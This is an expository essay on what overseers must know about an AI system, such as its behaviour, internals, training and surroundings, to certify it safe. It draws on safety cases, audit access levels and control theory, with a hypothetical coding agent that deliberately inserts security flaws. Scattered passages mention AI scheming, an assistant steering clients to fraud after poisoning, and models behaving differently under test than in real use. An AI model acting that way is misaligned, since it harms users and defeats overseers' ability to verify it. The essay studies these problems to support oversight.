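# How much overseers must know about an AI system to certify it safe

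## What a safety certificate claims and what there is to know about an AI system

A safety certificate is a claim that a system will not cause a particular harm, or will cause it only rarely, together with the evidence for the claim and the assumptions under which it holds. The overseer is whoever decides whether the system is safe enough, which may be the developer's own safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator. How strong a claim the overseer can responsibly sign depends on what they know about how the system works, how it behaved in tests, how its developers made it and where people will use it.

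The safety case comes from safety engineering. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced it in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Later, after accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, regulators relied less on prescriptive codes and made operators argue for the safety of their own systems, according to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003). The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. However, safety cases do not fit AI systems perfectly. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power could count on clear system boundaries and known ways of failing, but according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an AI system's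 behaviour varies with its instructions and its risks change with further training.

### The parts of a certificate

Nobody can argue that a thing is safe in every context. Kelly uses a house-brick as an example. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* accordingly covers only "a given application in a given operating environment". A certificate therefore has to name a bad event, the system, its conditions of use and the period covered. It also has to state whether the event will never happen or how often it may happen at most, and give the evidence and assumptions behind that claim.

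Suppose a software company wants to let an AI coding agent work on its product. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read a code base, edit files and run programs. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work. The company asks an overseer to certify that the agent will deliberately insert a security flaw in at most one task in a million.

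| Part | In the coding-agent certificate | A change, and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bad event | The agent deliberately inserts a security flaw | Without "deliberately", every careless flaw counts as well |
| System | One version of the model, with its tools and instructions | A new version or a new tool falls outside the claim |
| Conditions of use | Programming tasks set by the company's own staff | If strangers can also send text to the agent, the claim must cover attempts to manipulate it |
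| Period | Six months from approval | Over ten years, the claim must cover kinds of work that nobody has yet seen |
| Strength | At most one task in a million | "Never" is a claim that a single flaw refutes |
| Evidence | Test results, inspection of the model, training records | Without the training records the wording stands, with less behind it |
| Assumptions | Nobody alters the model; test tasks resemble real ones | Without the second assumption, the test results have no clear bearing on real use |

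The word "deliberately" excludes careless flaws, and coding agents often write insecure code without any intent. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues cut security-critical passages out of real C and C++ projects, asked agents to fill the gaps, and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was secure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced code that compiled and avoided the known flaw in 91% of attempts, compared with 42% when it was insecure. Everyday failure rates should be lower, because the experiment used places where a mistake was easy to make, but a one-in-a-million certificate that counted careless flaws would need them to be tens of thousands of times lower.

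Keeping the word "deliberately" makes the claim harder to check. In the example, it means that the agent's computation registers the code as insecure and selects it for that reason. An overseer cannot determine this cause just by reading the finished code, because the same lines can result from copying a bad example or from an aim to leave the system open to attack. Asking whether the agent can recognise the flaw doesn't help much either. When the researchers had agents review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases, but most of their explanations pointed to imitation of other code.

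Conditions of use matter just as much, because the same model can need a different certificate for a different use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people, and which wants a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5. DeepMind had already published a safety case for that model about scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend), but the robot maker could not reuse it. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where it could assume Google's own oversight. The claim also concerned severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while the robot maker's limit was $10 million.

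The number of deliberate flaws to expect depends on how long the claim lasts and how much the agent is used. At the permitted rate, a company that gives the agent a million tasks a year should expect one such flaw a year on average, and if the flaws occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 63%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one flaw can do. The claim should also have an expiry date, and a good reason for this is that changes in the model, the data it encounters or its conditions of use can make earlier results unrepresentative, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*.

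A safety certificate should state its assumptions even when the evidence is a mathematical proof. A proof shows only that a formal description of the system has some property. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding commitments for AI agents, stresses that such a proof does not establish whether the description fits the real system, running on real machines among real people.

### Three strengths of claim

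Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering physical systems, has precise terms for the strength of a safety claim. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sets out three levels. It describes a robot by its state $x_k$ at time step $k$ (its position and speed, say), the command $u_k$ from its controller, and a random disturbance $w_k$, such as a gust of wind. Each safety requirement $j$ becomes a function $c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)$ that is zero or negative as long as the requirement holds. For a car that has to stay in its lane, the function could give the distance by which the car has crossed the line.

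At the highest level, Level III, the system satisfies every requirement at every step up to the last step $N$:

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } k \in \{0, \dots, N\} \text{ and all } j.$$

This is a hard guarantee: given the assumptions, the bad event never happens. Level II is a probabilistic guarantee. The system satisfies requirement $j$ at each step with probability at least $p^j$, a number between 0 and 1:

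$$\Pr\left(c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\right) \ge p^j.$$

With $p^j = 1$ it would coincide with the hard guarantee. At Level I the design merely encourages safety. The requirement loosens to

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \ge 0,$$

and the designer adds a penalty $l_\epsilon(\epsilon)$ to the cost that the controller tries to minimise. The penalty is zero only if every $\epsilon_j$ is zero, so violations are expensive, but the controller will still commit one when the task makes it worth the price. Another form of Level I limits only the expected total of $c_k^j$ over a whole run, $E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k^j\right] \le d_j$, for a chosen threshold $d_j$.

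The scheme applies to the coding agent if $k$ indexes tasks and $c_k$ equals 1 when the agent deliberately inserts a flaw and 0 otherwise. A Level III certificate would rule out any such flaw. The company wants a Level II certificate with $p = 0.999999$. Level I roughly corresponds to penalising insecure code during training, which presumably makes the model write less of it but does not bound how much remains.

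"One task in a million" is still ambiguous. It could mean that every task carries a risk of at most one in a million, with the chance coming from randomness in how the model generates text. Or it could mean that the risk is one in a million for a task drawn at random from the company's work. An agent that always sabotages one particular project and leaves all others alone would fail the first, stricter standard, but it would meet the second as long as that project supplies no more than a millionth of the tasks. The example certificate makes only the second claim, which is an average over the mix of tasks the agent meets in use. Anyone with reason to fear being singled out would need the stricter claim.

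### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The values that the units take on while the model processes a text are its activations, which change with every input, while the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers first run a model on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. They then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, more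 carefully chosen data, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. To turn the model into an agent, they surround it with software that repeatedly carries out the commands it writes and adds the results to the text it reads next, until the task is finished. When a coding agent opens a file, the file's contents become part of its input, which is how insecure code nearby could affect the new code so strongly.

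### Behaviour, internals, origin and surroundings

An overseer could know four kinds of things about such an agent. Its behaviour is what it does in response to given inputs. Its internals are its weights, its activations and the computations that link them to the output. Its origin is the data, training methods and decisions that produced it. Its surroundings in use are the code bases it works on, the permissions it holds and the people or programs that check its work.

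Researchers disagree somewhat about how much weight a system's origin deserves. Feakins and colleagues criticise existing safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for looking mainly at the finished system at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step among many. Kelly reports that engineers typically consider arguments from a sound development process useful, but weaker than arguments from the product. The two positions are compatible. Records showing that nobody trained the coding agent on examples of sabotage would rule out one cause of the bad event, but the finished agent could still have a tendency to sabotage, since training can have unintended effects.

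How much it helps to know an AI system's surroundings depends on which bad event the certificate covers. The example certificate covers the agent inserting a deliberate flaw, which has already happened by the time a human reviewer catches the flaw, even if that is before release. If the company had instead asked for a certificate that no deliberate flaw reaches its customers, the reviewer's skill would be central. A developer may also be able to argue that a model is not capable enough to do the harm, which requires different knowledge.

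### Access, understanding and justified belief

Access is what the overseer can get at. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main types, three of them with names from software testing:

- Black-box access: the overseer can send inputs to the system and see the outputs, nothing more.
- Grey-box access: the overseer also sees some internal signals, such as certain activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
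- White-box access: the overseer has the full weights and activations, can compute gradients (how the output would change with a small change in a weight or an input), and can fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access: the overseer sees material about the system's development and use, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

The last type can accompany any of the others. It is the main way to learn about a system's origin and surroundings, just as white-box access is the main way to learn about its internals. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. They argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits.

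Definitions of grey-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines it as access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and records of tool use, but to nothing inside the model. In the paper's hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can match its logs against the assistant's actions, the model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data, and a regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause, with less confidence. "Grey-box" can sensibly cover access to either internal signals or logs, since neither includes the full weights.

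On a common view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), to understand something is to grasp connections. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled, for example, links the spill to the knee that jostled the table. An overseer can have all of a model's weights without this kind of grasp. As *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes, an overseer can look up any weight but cannot survey them all. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) adds that a trained network is fully transparent as mathematics, but in general nobody can interpret the formula intelligibly in terms of the things it is about.

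The same goes for the training process. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that even designers with full access to it may not understand how a network learns. Training is sensitive to the initial weights and to the data, and each adjustment affects the next. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible because these features are fundamental to how networks learn. Their philosophical argument about learning in general still allows for partial understanding of particular mechanisms, which may be all a certificate requires.

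Finally, justified belief requires good grounds and is distinct from both access and understanding. The traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* treats truth, belief and justification as separate conditions for knowledge. An overseer can therefore weigh the evidence properly, sign the coding-agent certificate with good reason, and still be wrong. An overseer can also have good reason to sign without personally understanding the model. Barrett and colleagues call this warranted deference. The decision-maker cannot reconstruct part of the argument, but knows what role it plays and can defend trusting the people who produced it. They propose that the decision-maker keep a register of everything not understood and record whether the decision depends on each entry. The coding agent's overseer can sign without knowing how the model keeps track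 of file names, but not without knowing whether anything inside it responds differently to a test than to real work.

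## Guarantees for systems whose dynamics are known

Control engineers can prove, before a machine runs, that it will never reach certain dangerous states. They derive the proof from an equation for how the machine moves, so their knowledge of that equation limits what they can prove. This makes it possible to quantify how much a piece of knowledge helps an overseer.

### From a state equation to an invariant set

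The state equation gives the next state of a system from its present state, the controller's command and the disturbance. Brunke and colleagues write it as

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

In continuous time, the equation instead gives the rate of change of the state $x$, often in the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. The controller is a rule that computes the command $u$ from the measured state. Engineers also call it a feedback law because the command depends on what the system has just done.

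The safe set contains every state that does not count as harm. For a car that has to stay in its lane, it contains all positions between the lines. But a car between the lines may be heading for the edge too fast for any steering to keep it in the lane. Engineers therefore look for an invariant set inside the safe set, meaning a set that the state never leaves once inside. If the system starts in the invariant set, it stays safe forever, which is a hard guarantee.

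*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) calls a set controlled invariant if some controller could keep the state inside it, and forward invariant if a particular controller does. A designer can start by checking whether any such controller exists, but an overseer certifying a finished product needs forward invariance under the installed controller. Terms vary somewhat. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls the permitted states the constraint set and reserves "safe set" for an invariant set inside it.

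### A worked example

Take a system with a single number $x$ as its state, say a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. Its next value is

$$x' = 1.1x + u + w, \qquad |u| \le 1, \qquad |w| \le W.$$

Without control, any deviation grows by 10% per step. The controller measures $x$ and applies a push $u$ of at most 1, and then an unpredictable disturbance $w$ of at most $W$ arrives.

To find out whether the controller can hold the range $|x| \le r$, look at the edge, $x = r$. The strongest correction is $u = -1$, and the worst disturbance is $w = W$. The next state is still in the range if

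$$1.1r - 1 + W \le r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r \le 10(1 - W).$$

Beyond this limit, the worst disturbance moves the state further out even against the full push, so no controller can hold a larger range. $r$ must also be at least $W$, because the disturbance arrives after the controller has acted and can shift the next state by $W$ in either direction. Both conditions can be met only if $W \le 10/11$, so no range can be held under a larger disturbance. The largest range is 10 without disturbance and 5 at $W = 0.5$.

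Suppose the safe set is $|x| \le 8$ and $W = 0.5$. A vehicle at $x = 6$ is inside the safe set. In the worst case, though, its distance beyond 5 grows by 10% per step, from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21, even if the controller pushes back as hard as it can. The vehicle leaves the safe set on the twelfth step, so someone who watched only the first eleven would have seen no violation.

If the overseer knows only that the growth factor lies between 1.1 and 1.2, the certificate has to hold for 1.2 as well. The condition becomes $1.2r - 1 + W \le r$, and the certified range at $W = 0.5$ halves to 2.5. If the vehicle's true factor is 1.1, as before, a full push would still hold it within 5, but the overseer can no longer certify the states between 2.5 and 5.

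| What the overseer knows about the factor | $W = 0$ | $W = 0.5$ | $W = 0.8$ | $W = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1.1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | none |
| It lies between 1.1 and 1.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | none |

Not knowing any limit on the disturbance would be worse. If $w$ follows a bell curve, for example, every step has a small chance of a jump out of any given range, so one will eventually happen. The overseer could then offer only a probabilistic guarantee for a limited period.

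The derivation needed the following knowledge, step by step:

- To write the state equation: which quantities make up the state, and how the next state depends on them.
- To choose the safe set: which states count as harm.
- To find the best correction: how strongly the command acts, and in which direction.
- To find the worst case: the largest possible disturbance and the largest possible growth factor.
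- To apply the result to a real vehicle: that it starts inside the range, that its sensors measure $x$ correctly, and that it obeys the equation.

The second item on the list is already a problem for the coding agent in the example certificate, because no one knows which of the model's internal states amount to deliberately inserting a security flaw.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

If a system has one state variable, an engineer can check the endpoints of an interval. A walking robot has many variables, and its invariant sets can have complicated shapes. Engineers therefore look for a function that maps the state to a single number, and prove that this number stays within a limit.

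A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the version for systems with a controller. At every state, some permitted command must achieve

$$\dot{V}(x, u) \le -\gamma(V(x)),$$

where $\gamma$ is a strictly increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. A suitable controller can then bring the system to the target. In the worked example without disturbance, $V = |x|$ meets the discrete-time counterpart of this condition everywhere within $|x| < 10$, because the controller can always make the next $|x|$ smaller than the present one. With $W = 0.5$ the state cannot settle at zero, but from anywhere within $|x| < 5$ the controller can still bring it to within 0.5 of zero.

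A barrier function $h$ is positive inside the set that the state must not leave, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, for a smooth $h$ whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant in continuous time exactly if $\dot{h} \ge 0$ at every boundary point. A control barrier function extends the condition to the interior. At every state, it requires

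$$\sup_{u} \dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is again strictly increasing with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. The closer the state comes to the boundary, the more slowly it may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues show that any sufficiently smooth controller that respects this limit makes the set forward invariant. Conversely, if any control law at all keeps a closed and bounded set of this kind invariant, then $h$ is a control barrier function for it.

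Lyapunov conditions are stricter than safety requires. They make every smaller level set invariant too, so the system must keep moving towards the target even though staying within the boundary would be enough. The worked example shows the difference at $x = 4$ with $W = 0.5$. Let $h = 5 - |x|$ be the remaining margin. In discrete time a state can jump over a boundary, so a safety condition has to limit the whole step, for instance by letting the margin shrink by at most half. At $x = 4$ the margin is 1, so the next state may be at most 4.5 even in the worst case. This requires $4.4 + u + 0.5 \le 4.5$, or $u \le -0.4$. The Lyapunov condition requires $|x|$ to fall, which means $u < -0.9$.

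The slack leaves room for a second controller that performs the task. Ames and colleagues describe a filter that changes the task controller's command as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition. At $x = 4$, the filter would change a command of 0.3 to −0.4 but leave a command of −0.7 unaltered. The proof does not depend on how the task controller works, so that controller could be a neural network that no one understands. An overseer can therefore certify a system with an opaque component, provided that the filter sets the final command and the overseer knows the dynamics of the system receiving it.

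Barrier conditions also give some protection against errors in the model. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or modelling errors push the state out of the safe set, the same controllers will drive it back. This is valuable in practice, but a hard guarantee would already have failed when the state left the set.

### Guarantees with partly unknown dynamics

Robust control keeps the hard guarantee when part of the dynamics is unknown but the engineer has a reliable bound on that part. Brunke and colleagues describe the usual linear case as

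$$x_{k+1} = (\bar{A} + \hat{A})x_k + (\bar{B} + \hat{B})u_k + w_k,$$

where the engineer knows $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$, and knows only that the combined effect of the other terms lies in some bounded set. The engineer designs one controller that keeps the system stable for everything in that set, and never changes it afterwards. The second row of the table above is a small instance, with a factor of 1.15 and an error of up to 0.05. If the true error is larger than the bound, the proof no longer applies.

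Tube-based predictive control adds explicit limits on states and commands. A predictive controller plans a sequence of commands, applies the first one, and then plans again from the new state. The plan ignores disturbances, but a second, simpler controller keeps the true state within a fixed distance of the planned one. The region within that distance of the plan is called the tube. If the plan stays far enough inside the limits to leave room for the tube, the true state stays within the limits for every disturbance within the bound.

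In the worked example with $W = 0.5$, the second controller can add a push of −1.1 times the deviation from the plan. This cancels all of the deviation except the newest disturbance, so the tube extends 0.5 to either side. The corrections can use up to 0.55 of the available push, leaving 0.45 for the plan, which is enough to hold a planned state of up to 4.5. The true state therefore stays within 5. In this simple case the method certifies the largest possible range. In bigger systems engineers usually have to overestimate the tube, which makes the certified range smaller than it could be.

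Adaptive control is for cases where the engineer knows the form of the equation but not the values of some constants in it. Brunke and colleagues write the typical model as

$$x_{k+1} = \bar{f}_x(x_k) + \bar{f}_u(x_k)u_k + \bar{f}_\theta(x_k)\theta,$$

with three known functions and an unknown parameter $\theta$. The controller adjusts its estimate of $\theta$ as the system runs. What usually survives is stability: the state stays bounded, or the system comes to behave like a chosen stable one. The estimate itself need not converge to the true value, and Brunke and colleagues add that adaptive controllers tend to overfit to the latest observations. Stability alone also gives no assurance that the state stays in the safe set while the estimate is still poor. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) addresses this by carrying barrier functions over to adaptive control.

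Learning can recover some of the certified range if the prior knowledge is good enough. Suppose the factor in the worked example lies between 1.1 and 1.2, the vehicle is at 2.5 and the controller applies the full push. The next state is 1.35. Since the disturbance was at least −0.5, the factor times 2.5 can be at most 1.35 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.85, so the factor is at most 1.14. The certified range grows from 2.5 to about 3.6. If the next state had been 1.75, the same calculation would have given an upper limit of 1.3, and the overseer would have learned nothing because the factor was already known to be at most 1.2. The inference also depends on the bound $W$, which a single observation could not have provided.

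### How much uncertainty feedback can handle

When too little is known about a system, no feedback law can control it. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys theorems that cover all possible feedback laws, however complicated. The theorems allow commands of any size, so if control fails, the cause is missing information rather than a weak motor.

One theorem concerns the system $y_{t+1} = \theta f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}$, with control input $u$ and random noise $w$. The designer knows the function $f$, which grows like $y^b$ for large $y$, but not the constant $\theta$. If $b$ is below 4, a standard adaptive controller stabilises the system. If $b$ is 4 or more, then under every feedback law the state has a positive probability of growing to infinity faster than exponentially. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*,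 found the same limit of 4 for bounded noise.

A rough calculation shows where the 4 comes from. The step from $y_{t-1}$ to $y_t$ reveals $\theta f(y_{t-1})$ up to the noise, so the remaining error in $\theta$ is about $1/y_{t-1}^b$. The next step multiplies this error by $y_t^b$, which makes the next state about $(y_t/y_{t-1})^b$. If we write the size of $y_t$ as $10^{d_t}$, then $d_{t+1}$ is about $b(d_t - d_{t-1})$. With $b = 3$, a run that begins with $d$ equal to 1 and 2 continues with 3, 3 and 0, and the state is small again. With $b = 4$, it continues with 4, 8 and 16. The controller's estimate of $\theta$ keeps improving, but the state grows faster than the error shrinks. Without noise, a single informative step would reveal $\theta$ exactly, and Guo notes that control would then be trivial for any $b$.

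Knowing less about the form of the equation lowers the limit. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) shows that if the exponent is unknown within an interval, the limit falls from 4 to $3\sqrt{3}/2$, about 2.6. If the designer has a finite list of possible exponents, the limit stays at 4. A controller can therefore cope with an exponent that is either 2 or 3, but not with one that may lie anywhere between them. More unknown constants also lower the limit, and Guo reports that with enough of them, feedback can fail for any exponent above 1. *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) derives the limits when the designer also does not know how strongly the command acts.

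Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, went further and assumed no known form at all. Their system is

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1},$$

where $f$ can be any function from numbers to numbers, and the noise is bounded by some constant that the designer need not know. They measure the size of the uncertainty by the generalised Lipschitz norm

$$\|f\| = \lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \sup_{x, y} \frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{|x - y| + \alpha}.$$

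This is roughly the steepest slope of $f$ over long distances, ignoring jumps of limited size. A bounded function has norm 0, and $f(x) = 1.1x$ has norm 1.1. The designer knows only that the norm is at most $L$. Xie and Guo proved that everything depends on whether $L$ is below $3/2 + \sqrt{2}$, about 2.91:

- If $L < 3/2 + \sqrt{2}$, there is a single feedback law that keeps the state and the command bounded for every such $f$ and every starting state.
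- If $L \ge 3/2 + \sqrt{2}$, then for every feedback law and every starting state there is some such $f$ for which the state grows without bound.

Their controller estimates $f$ at the present state from the nearest earlier state, and steers towards the middle of the range covered so far. Suppose the state has just landed a distance $d$ outside the old range, and the range including it now has width $R$. Apart from bounded terms, the estimate is wrong by at most $Ld$, so the next state can overshoot the edge by $Ld - R/2$. If the range has just grown from 1 to 2 and $L = 2$, the next overshoots are at most 1 and 0.5. After that the state lands inside the range, which has stopped growing at 3.5. With $L = 3$, the overshoots can be 2, 4 and 8, and the range doubles at every step. In general the widths follow

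$$R_{t+1} = \left(L + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)R_t - L R_{t-1},$$

and for slopes above 1 this can grow for ever exactly if $(L + 1/2)^2 \ge 4L$, which gives the threshold.

Above the threshold, a designer who knows only $L$ has no guarantee for the whole class, because for every feedback law chosen in advance there is an $f$ on which the data arrive too late to keep the state bounded. A designer who knew the particular $f$ could still cancel it with $u = -f(y)$, however steep it was. Even below the threshold, the guarantee is weaker than in the worked example. The state stays bounded, but how far it strays depends on $f$ and the noise, so an overseer without further knowledge cannot promise that it stays within 5.

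Xie and Guo show that the threshold rises if the designer knows a symmetry of the system, so that the value of $f$ at $x$ also reveals its value at $-x$. *Universal Stabilization with Six Records* (Yao, 2026) proves that one controller that keeps only six past observations can stabilize the system for every $L$ below the threshold, without knowing $L$ or the bound on the noise.

The number of state variables matters much more. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) extends the theorem to systems whose variables all influence one another. The threshold is at least 1.4 for two variables, but below 1.141 for 100 and below 1.01975 for 1,000. A system with a slope below 1 stays bounded without any control, so with 1,000 variables and no other knowledge, feedback adds almost nothing to what can be guaranteed.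 Liu also shows that above the threshold, the state can grow without bound even with no disturbance.

The controller also has to measure often enough. Guo considers a system that runs continuously, with a controller that measures it and updates its command only once every $h$ seconds. If the unknown dynamics can grow with slope $L$, control is possible when $Lh$ is below log 4 (about 1.39), and no controller can guarantee stability when $Lh$ exceeds 7.53. Guo did not determine whether control is possible for values in between.

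### The good regulator theorem

A much-cited theorem seems to require far more knowledge than any of this. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, concluded that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system well must make a model of it. Principia Cybernetica Web turns the title into a *Law of Regulatory Models*, which holds that a regulator must be or contain a model of its system. Some writers on AI safety extend this law to overseers and conclude that checking an AI system requires something as complex as the system.

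The theorem itself is modest. A system produces an event $s$ from a set $S$ with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds with an event $r$ from a set $R$, which it may choose at random with probabilities $p(r \mid s)$. Together the two events determine an outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z),$$

which measures how spread out they are and is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping $h: S \to R$. In other words, it always gives the same response $h(s)$ to the same event $s$.

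The proof supposes that an optimal regulator sometimes answers $s$ with $r_1$ and sometimes with $r_2$, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the response with the more common outcome would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All responses that it gives to $s$ must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep just one of them. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely events. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose its response to one of them gets one outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits, while always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome would give an entropy of zero.

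Critics have attacked almost every step from this theorem to the popular reading. In the theorem, "model" means only that the response is a function of the system's state, so even a constant function qualifies. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green sloped so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator and counts as a "model" of the hole's location.

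The theorem's standard for a "good" regulator is just as weak, because it requires only that outcomes have low entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F has very low outcome entropy. The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others can be equally successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Thobani replies that a regulator with some randomness may be easier to build.

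Another problem is that the proof assumes a regulator with direct and perfect access to the system's state, which most real controllers lack. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, observes that under this assumption a regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model. In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway objects that a thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, but not the weather, which is the disturbance. The author replies that one can divide the feedback loop into time steps and apply the diagram to each. Conant and Ashby themselves held that their theorem covers such feedback, but considered it inferior because the regulator can respond only after the outcome has gone wrong. Either way, a thermostat regulates temperature without representing the weather, the walls or the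 heater's power.

Two later results support part of the popular reading. In one, Wentworth describes a regulator that receives some information, can store only a summary of it, and later learns which task it has to perform. If the regulator performs optimally with the smallest possible summary, and the possible tasks are varied enough, the summary must encode exactly the probabilities of the system's states given that information. Such a summary is a model in a serious sense, and the regulator needs it because the possible tasks are so varied. An overseer deciding on one certificate for one bad event has only one task, and can ignore everything that has no bearing on that event.

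*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl et al., 2025) proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The proof builds these beliefs directly from an invariant set. They can be trivial. For example, an observer can interpret a doorstop as having a single unchanging belief that the state is somewhere in the set. For the controller in the worked example without disturbance, the corresponding belief could simply be "$x$ is between −10 and 10".

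### What the overseer has to know

Running a controller takes less knowledge than certifying one. PID controllers, the most common kind in industry, compute the command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's current trend. Guo (2019), in *Feedback and Uncertainty*, calls them model-free and reports that they make up more than 95% of control loops in process control. He adds that many are believed to be poorly tuned, and that theorists have yet to explain why they work so well on nonlinear systems with uncertain dynamics. A plant can run such a controller for years without a model of the process, but that record does not give an overseer grounds for a hard guarantee.

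The overseer needs some facts about the system for a hard guarantee, but far fewer than a full model contains. In the worked example, it was enough to know the strength of the command and limits on the growth factor and the disturbance. The overseer did not need to know the exact growth factor, what causes the disturbance or how often each value occurs. Similarly, Xie and Guo note that an engineer can check their condition on the norm of $f$ without knowing the whole function. But the limits must be true. If the disturbance in the example can reach 0.6 and the overseer has assumed a limit of 0.5, a vehicle that starts at 5 can leave its certified range on the first step.

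## What must be assumed before data can yield a guarantee

Measurements alone cannot establish a limit such as the largest possible disturbance. An engineer who has recorded a million disturbances, none above 0.5, may still record one of 0.6 tomorrow.

Tests have the same weakness. Suppose a system's input is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the system is safe wherever its safety margin $m(x)$ is zero or more. An overseer tests it at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and measures a margin of 0.5 each time. A margin of 0.5 everywhere would produce these results, but so would a margin that drops below zero between 0.21 and 0.22. More tests would shrink the gaps between tested inputs but not close them. Unless the overseer can test every possible input, a hard guarantee requires an assumption about the margin at untested inputs.

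### A limit on steepness

The simplest such assumption is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the margin can change with the input:

$$|m(x) - m(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|.$$

If $L = 10$, a margin of 0.5 at one input cannot fall below zero within 0.5/10 = 0.05 of that input. Each test then covers an interval of width 0.1, so the overseer's ten tests cover the whole range. They guarantee that the margin never falls below zero in that range, provided the assumed value of $L$ is correct.

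The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If the input consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, the possible inputs fill a $d$-dimensional unit cube. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each test covers a cube with sides of 0.1, so the overseer needs $10^d$ tests. This is 10 tests in one dimension, a million in six and $10^{100}$ in a hundred. At a billion tests per second, the hundred-dimensional case would take more than $10^{83}$ years. No arrangement of the tests can reduce this number, because each test covers at most $10^{-d}$ of the volume.

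The number of tests needed depends on the margin and the choice of distance as well as the dimension. If the overseer had measured a margin of 5 in the middle of the cube, that single test would have covered the whole cube, in any number of dimensions. If $L$ only limits the change relative to the sum of the coordinate differences, a regular grid in six dimensions needs 60 tests per dimension, or about 47 billion in total.

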